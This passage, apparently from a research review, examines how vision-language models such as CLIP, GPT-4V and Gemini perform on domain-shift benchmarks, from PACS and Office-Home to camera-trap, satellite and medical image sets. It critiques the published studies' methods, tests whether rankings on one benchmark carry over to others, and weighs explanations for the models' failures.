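| Gemini Pro Vision | 99.3 | 99.5 | 83.8 | 94.2 |

CLIP's errors on PACS fell from 70 to 14 when the pictures were given a new style, though they should have risen if the style moved the pictures away from what the models know. The generator probably turned rough sketches into clearer pictures, much as it seems to have removed competing objects from VLCS scenes. Clearer pictures may not prevent errors on Office-Home, which has 65 classes. If a generated "marker" looks like a pen, every model that answers "pen" is marked wrong.

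On the generated pictures, GPT-4V has the lowest accuracy of the four models on PACS, is behind both LLaVA and Gemini on VLCS, and loses the most points on Office-Home. For these pictures, the results don't support Han and colleagues' conclusion that the tests demonstrate GPT-4V's exceptional stability and that it "almost surpassed other methods".

A better test would compare each source picture with its generated counterpart. People who hadn't seen the label would first name the object in each generated picture, and only pictures they could identify would count. The testers would also repeat failed queries until every model had answered for every picture. These changes would exclude spoiled pictures and score every model on the same pictures, but the styles might still not be new to the models, since an image generator learns its styles from existing pictures.

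Testing models on newly commissioned drawings of the PACS and Office-Home classes would be a cleaner check for contamination, because no existing model could have trained on them. If GPT-4o or a newer model scored as well on the new sketches as on the old ones, copies of the test images couldn't explain its accuracy, although its training data might still contain millions of other sketches.

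## Whether high scores carry over to other kinds of shift

The four models that Han and colleagues tested in 2023 all scored at least 96% on PACS, but they scored only 21% to 52% on pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras and 15% to 27% on satellite images. At detecting tumours, they did little better than guessing. Later models have improved on several of these datasets, but a high PACS score is still a poor guide to accuracy on them, and a worse one than a high Office-Home score.

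### The same models on harder images

Han and colleagues used the same prompt template for all their datasets and about 1,800 images from most of them. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap pictures from four locations, and each location is a domain. iWildCam has similar pictures from many more places. FMoW asks how people use the land in a satellite image, and its domains differ in date and region. Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, consists of small patches of tissue from five Dutch hospitals. HAM10000 covers seven skin conditions and NIH-Chest covers chest X-rays. DrugOOD Assay shows drawings of molecules that are either "active" or "inactive" in a laboratory test. All figures are percentages of usable answers:

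| Dataset | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/16 | LLaVA-1.5 13B | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 10.0 | 21.4 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| FMoW | 1.6 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| iWildCam | under 0.5 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 34.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| HAM10000 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 34.1 | 33.5 |
| NIH-Chest | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| DrugOOD Assay | 50.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 49.0 |

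GPT-4V scored 23.8% on FMoW, about 15 times chance, so it recognised something in many of the satellite images. On the molecules, as on Camelyon17, each model seems to have given almost every picture the same answer. Of the pictures CLIP got wrong across two versions of the molecule dataset, GPT-4V answered 359 and got them all right, while LLaVA got one of 360 right.

These results limit what Camelyon17 can show about robustness. A model that can't recognise tumours in slides from any hospital will have a small domain gap, because its accuracy can't fall much further when the hospital changes. The images do contain enough information for the task, since the best trained method that Zhang and colleagues list reaches 94.8%.

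TerraIncognita is also hard for trained networks. Plain training (ERM) scores 47.8%, slightly above GPT-4V, and 15 of the 20 trained methods in Han and colleagues' comparison beat GPT-4V. On this dataset, GPT-4V has no advantage over a ResNet-50 trained on other camera locations, although Han and colleagues describe GPT-4V's performance as exceptional "across the board".

### One model, two very different scores

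Reported accuracies on TerraIncognita vary so much that a single figure means little. Xu and colleagues measured 60.5% for GPT-4o. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) reports 29.3%, also without examples in the prompt. The second sample had only 270 pictures, but sampling error would explain only five or six points of the 31-point difference.

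The two tests differed in other ways. Jiang and colleagues used the same number of pictures from each of nine classes, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over the four locations, so common animals probably counted for more. Jiang and colleagues also put several pictures in each request, which can change a model's answers.

The list of classes may also differ. Zhang and colleagues report chance accuracy on TerraIncognita as 0.143, which implies seven classes, while Han and colleagues list ten. This might be why GPT-4V scores 61.9% in the 2024 version of Zhang and colleagues' study and 45.9% in Han and colleagues'. On FMoW, the two studies' scores differ by less than two points for GPT-4V and by even less for LLaVA and Gemini Pro Vision.

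### What later models changed

The two versions of Zhang and colleagues' study show the effect of newer models within one set of tests (accuracies in per cent):

| Dataset | Gemini Pro Vision | Gemini-1.5 | Qwen-VL | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 66.8 | 69.0 | 37.8 | 58.5 |
| FMoW | 26.8 | 31.2 | 3.8 | 34.0 |
| iWildCam | 68.2 | 74.8 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| HAM10000 | 41.0 | 57.1 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
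| Camelyon17 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 58.8 |

Qwen gained over 20 points on each of the first three datasets. It probably scored zero on iWildCam earlier because it didn't answer in the required form, so part of its gain there may have little to do with recognising animals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models make near-random predictions on every medical and molecular dataset. On HAM10000, however, Gemini-1.5 scores 57.1% and GPT-4 48.7%, where chance is 14.3%. If one skin condition were much more common than the rest, a model could reach such a score by predicting it every time. Jiang and colleagues ruled this out in their own test by using equal numbers of images from each class. GPT-4o still scored 34.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33.3%, which is more than twice chance but far too low for medical use.

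They also found that GPT-4o scored 77% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71% on 100 patches from Camelyon17. The margin of error is about nine points either way, but both results are clearly above chance. Zhang and colleagues report 48.5% for Gemini-1.5 on the same dataset, so the result may depend on the prompt or on sending several patches at once. Still, the above-chance results suggest that general models may have some ability to detect tumours without examples.

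Satellite images aren't always difficult either. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Gemini both scored 91% on UCMerced, which has 21 kinds of land use. On EuroSAT, which has ten, GPT-4o scored 55.4% and Gemini 36.2%. Since accuracy varies this much between satellite datasets, the overhead view can't be the only cause of the low scores.

*Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) compares general models with models built for satellite images and rates each benchmark's contamination risk. It distinguishes strict zero-shot evaluation from running a model without adapting it, because an unadapted model may already have been trained on the benchmark.

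*WildIng* (2026) trained a CLIP-type model on data from outside TerraIncognita, including African camera-trap pictures, then tested it on TerraIncognita's two test sets. The model scored 50.1% on one and 40.0% on the other. One set contains pictures from camera locations used in the benchmark's training data, and the other contains pictures from new locations. *WildIng*'s model had not trained on either group of locations, so the ten-point difference must come from something else, such as harder pictures or a different mix of animals.

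None of these studies tested GPT-5 or a later flagship model on TerraIncognita, Camelyon17 or DrugOOD. The failures described here occurred in models from 2023 to 2025, and some may no longer occur in newer ones.

### Whether the ranking carries over

A benchmark that is too easy can still be useful if the models that do best on it also do best elsewhere. The Spearman coefficients below test this using the 2025 results from Zhang and colleagues. They measure how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. They cover 12 of the 15 models. The other three scored about zero on Office-Home and are excluded because they apparently failed at the answer format. The HAM10000 score for mPLUG-Owl comes from the 2024 version.

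| Ranking on | TerraIncognita | FMoW | iWildCam | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| VLCS | 0.37 | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Office-Home | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With 12 models, a coefficient below about 0.59 could easily arise by chance, and all the PACS coefficients are below that level. Ten of the 12 models score between 96.9% and 100% on PACS, so most of the ranking depends on differences of a point or less. The VLCS row is of little use because it is based partly on the doubtful scores for GPT-4, CLIP and the open generative models.

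Office-Home predicts how models rank on FMoW, iWildCam and HAM10000 much better. Its agreement with iWildCam is almost perfect because the five models that score zero on iWildCam are also the five lowest on Office-Home. One of them, CogVLM, scores 65.6% on TerraIncognita, so it can recognise many animals in camera-trap pictures. Both Office-Home and iWildCam require a model to choose from a long list of names, and the agreement may partly reflect that ability.

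Scores on TerraIncognita don't closely track scores on any of the three benchmarks. CLIP ViT-L/14-336 is third on Office-Home but last on TerraIncognita, with 13.3%. Xu and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/16 and InternVL3-8B are within 0.1 points of each other on PACS, but InternVL3-8B leads by 13.4 points on TerraIncognita. They also found that a version of CLIP trained on the other camera locations (DGCLDTP) scores 63.3% on TerraIncognita, above GPT-4o's 60.5%, although GPT-4o scores higher on all three benchmarks.

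Larger models don't necessarily help either. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP models of several sizes and found that accuracy on TerraIncognita fell noticeably as size increased. But larger CLIP models do far better on PACS sketches. A change that helps a model recognize objects in a different drawing style may therefore not help it recognize a half-hidden animal at night.

### Three explanations for the failures

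Zhang and colleagues considered three possible reasons why models fail on medical and molecular images: the models might misread the specialist terms in the prompt, their visual features might lack the information needed to tell the classes apart, or the features might be good enough but the models might not have learned which features go with which class names. They conclude that the third, which they call "mapping deficiency", is the main cause.

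To test whether the models misread terms, they added explanations of the field and the categories to the prompt. The table shows three models' accuracy in per cent with the basic and the richer prompt, using figures from the 2024 version. CT-XCOV is a two-class set of lung scans.

| Dataset | LLaVA | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 50.8 → 55.5 | 46.2 → 43.0 | 50.2 → 50.6 |
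| HAM10000 | 36.3 → 62.1 | 53.0 → 29.1 | 41.0 → 41.0 |
| CT-XCOV | 50.9 → 33.3 | 43.2 → 53.4 | 49.8 → 69.7 |
| DrugOOD Assay | 62.3 → 50.1 | 42.1 → 5.0 | 52.2 → 53.4 |

The 2025 version reuses the richer-prompt results for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision but compares them with basic-prompt results for GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5. The differences it reports for those models, including GPT-4's apparent fall from 0.504 to 0.050 on a molecular task, therefore combine a change of prompt with a change of model version.

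Zhang and colleagues call the improvement negligible, which is fair on average, but some scores rose and others fell by 20 points or more. LLaVA's gain on HAM10000 could mean that it had misinterpreted the names of the skin conditions, or that the new wording made it predict a common condition more often.

The 2025 version adds a direct test of whether models understood the prompts. GPT-4o wrote questions about each prompt, other models answered them, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of ten. Gemini-1.5 and Qwen2-VL scored between 9.0 and 10, while answers in shuffled order scored between 1.3 and 3.0. But GPT-2, a small text-only model from 2019, scored between 5.7 and 6.7 on the basic prompts, so many of the questions must have been answerable by repeating words from the prompt. The test shows that the newer models could read the instructions, but it doesn't show whether they could recognise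 a tumour.

In one example from Han and colleagues, GPT-4V misread the question, objecting that a chemical structure has no active or inactive state "in the context of physical motion or activity". They corrected this by telling it to answer as a chemistry expert, but accuracy rose only from 51.4% to 52.5%, which is within sampling error.

### What the linear classifier can and can't show

To test the visual features, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them, using labelled images. If $u$ is again CLIP's vector for the picture, zero-shot CLIP and the trained classifier choose a class in almost the same way:

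$$\hat{y}_{\text{zero-shot}} = \arg\max_k \; u \cdot v_k, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{trained}} = \arg\max_k \; (u \cdot w_k + b_k).$$

CLIP calculates the weights $v_k$ from the class name, whereas the trained classifier learns $w_k$ and $b_k$ from labelled pictures. If the trained classifier does much better, the features must contain useful information that the weights from the class names didn't use.

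The reported gains are large (accuracies in per cent):

| Dataset | Chance | Zero-shot CLIP | Trained classifier on CLIP features | Best trained method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 84.0 | 96.5 |
| NIH-Chest | 5.0 | 5.0 | 74.0 | 29.4 |
| DrugOOD Assay | 50.0 | 29.2 | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| FMoW | 11.6 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 38.0 |

The results for FMoW and NIH-Chest are hard to believe, because a simple classifier on frozen CLIP features should not reach 100% on a dataset where the best specialised method reaches 38%. The classifier may have been trained on images from the same regions and hospitals as the test images, or had to distinguish fewer classes. Either would have made its task easier than the zero-shot test.

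The gain on the molecules looks larger than it should because CLIP's baseline score of 29.2% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Unusable answers can't explain the low score, since CLIP always picks one of the two classes. Compared with chance, the classifier gained 26 points instead of 47.

Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't isolate the missing link between features and names, because labelled images teach a classifier both which name belongs to which kind of picture and which differences between pictures matter. In Camelyon17, for example, a model might group patches by the strength of the purple stain and ignore the shape of the cells. Labels would correct this, but the classifier would score just as well if the classes were called A and B, so the problem wasn't the word "tumour".

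A more specific test would have the model sort unlabelled patches into two groups and then name each group. If the groups matched the pathologists' labels but the model gave them the wrong names, the problem would be the link between the concept and its name. If the patches were grouped by stain or hospital instead, the model would lack the concept.

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about CLIP's features in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*. They wanted to find the labelled images most similar to a test image, and they argue that the features lack the detail to do this for medical images. Both findings could be right. Similarity depends on all the features at once, so stain and brightness may dominate it, while a trained classifier can give more weight to the few features that reveal a tumour.

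The models therefore probably have at least some of the relevant visual information for several datasets. The evidence doesn't show whether they lack the name for a class or the concept itself. It is also weak evidence about GPT-4 and Gemini, because the classifier used features from CLIP and other open models.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

The remaining evidence that high scores don't carry over to other kinds of shift comes from tests whose prompts include labelled pictures from the task. The model's weights stay the same, but these tests aren't zero-shot because the model receives answers before it classifies the test image, so their results can't be added to a zero-shot ranking.

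Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini up to eight examples from the same distribution as the test images (accuracies in per cent):

| Dataset | GPT-4, none | GPT-4, eight | Gemini, none | Gemini, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 64.2 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| NIH-Chest | 63.4 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| HAM10000 | 54.4 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| CT-XCOV | 50.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 50.4 |
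| DrugOOD Assay | 44.7 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 46.5 |

These tasks were easier than the earlier ones. On NIH-Chest, GPT-4 scored 9.8% in the ordinary test but 63.4% in this one without any examples. The researchers balanced the test and apparently reduced it to two groups of classes, so a score of 73.6% is some way above chance but doesn't show that GPT-4 could diagnose the full range of lung diseases.

Examples can also help without teaching the model any class names. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on TerraIncognita rose when they sent more unlabelled pictures in each request. They attribute such gains partly to the model adjusting to the images' style and the range of classes, and partly to the model using its own earlier answers as examples. A tester could measure how much the labels contribute by showing the same example pictures with no labels or with shuffled ones.

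Many more examples can bring larger gains. With up to about 2,000 in the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 77% to a best of 90% on Camelyon17 and from 29.3% to a best of 59.3% on TerraIncognita. Jiang and colleagues chose the number of examples that gave the best test results, which inflates these figures slightly. On DrugOOD, GPT-4o went from 50% to 55% on 200 images, which isn't clear evidence of a gain. The open models Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5 didn't benefit from examples.

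### Examples from another domain

In practice, someone may have labelled images from one hospital and need to classify images from another. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4V one example from each of two classes, both from a different domain than the test images. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on Camelyon17, 8.4 on lung images with pneumonia or COVID-19, 2.4 on DrugOOD Assay and 16.7 on NIH-Chest. In the 2024 version of their study, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4V gained 16.2 points on iWildCam with two examples from another domain and 28.8 with eight.

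Zhou and colleagues found the reverse with Gemini. One random example from another domain lowered accuracy on four medical datasets, by 0.3 points on Camelyon17 and up to 8.2 on the COVID data. The results probably differ because a single example shows only one class, which the model may then favour, whereas the other two studies used balanced examples.

Experiments with skewed examples support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4V and Gemini eight examples in proportions such as 7:1 or 2:6 instead of 4:4. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was about six points. A clinic that picked its examples from recent patients could easily produce such a skew.

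The choice of example also matters. Zhou and colleagues tested 50 different single examples on 77 tissue patches and found that Gemini classified 73 of the patches correctly with at least one of them. They present this as a potential gain of 40 points, but the figure doesn't show how much choosing a good example could help, because a model guessing at random between two labels would almost certainly get every patch right at least once in 50 attempts.

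Their trained selection method is stronger evidence. It retrains an image network on labelled pictures from the other hospitals, then uses it to pick seven examples for each test image. Accuracy rose by 34.2 points on Camelyon17 and 16.9 on HAM10000. But if most of the seven examples have the correct label, Gemini could do well by repeating the most common label. Comparing its accuracy with that of a majority vote among the seven labels would show how much Gemini adds.

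Examples in the prompt can also mislead a model. Zhang and colleagues arranged them so that each class appeared in only one domain, then reversed the pairing in the test. In a camera-trap version, the prompt might show deer only by day and coyotes only at night, and the test would show the reverse. On coloured handwritten digits, two such examples lowered GPT-4V's accuracy from 89.6% to 49.0%, but with eight it recovered to 80.3%. On DomainNet, GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 85% to 73% with two examples and rose to 97% with eight. Gemini improved on the digits but declined on DomainNet. Misleading examples can therefore lower accuracy, most clearly when there are only two, but the effect is too inconsistent to predict.

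### Reasoning before the answer

On TerraIncognita, reasoning before answering raised the probability InternVL3-8B assigned to the correct answer by 43.3 percentage points without training. This isn't a gain in accuracy, which would have taken the model from 46.8% to 90%, about 20 points above the best result Xu and colleagues obtained after training. Probability can rise on pictures the model already classified correctly, and once an explanation names an animal, that name becomes a very likely answer. If the explanations came from the set GPT-4o wrote for the study, part of the rise would reflect GPT-4o's ability to recognise the animals.

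Accuracy after training gives a less favourable picture of reasoning. These are the averages over the four camera locations, in per cent:

| Training on the other locations | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 46.8 |
| Class labels only | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o's explanations only | 66.0 | 64.6 |
| Labels and explanations | 68.7 | 67.2 |
| Full method, with the model's own explanations | 70.9 | 70.7 |

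Training on explanations alone was slightly worse than training on labels. Xu and colleagues argue that the model has to learn a long text before it reaches the class name, and that GPT-4o's detailed remarks on background and viewpoint are hard to imitate. Combining explanations with labels helped, especially once the model wrote its own explanations. Training on labels alone raised the larger model's accuracy by 20 points, and the full method gained about four points over labels alone.

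The full method made accuracy only slightly more even across locations. After training, InternVL3-8B's accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 81.7%, a domain gap of 20.4 points, down from 23.2. GPT-4o, without training, had a smaller gap of 16.8 points but was less accurate at every location.

Researchers have also begun to test models that reason by default. *TerraIncognita* (2025), an insect benchmark that shares only its name with the camera-trap set, includes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 among 12 models. The models identify each insect's order, family, genus and species, and can answer "Unknown" when unsure, an ability that PACS, VLCS and Office-Home don't test. But comparing o3 with other models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, since they also differ in training data and size. Isolating it would require testing one model on the same pictures with its reasoning switched on and off.
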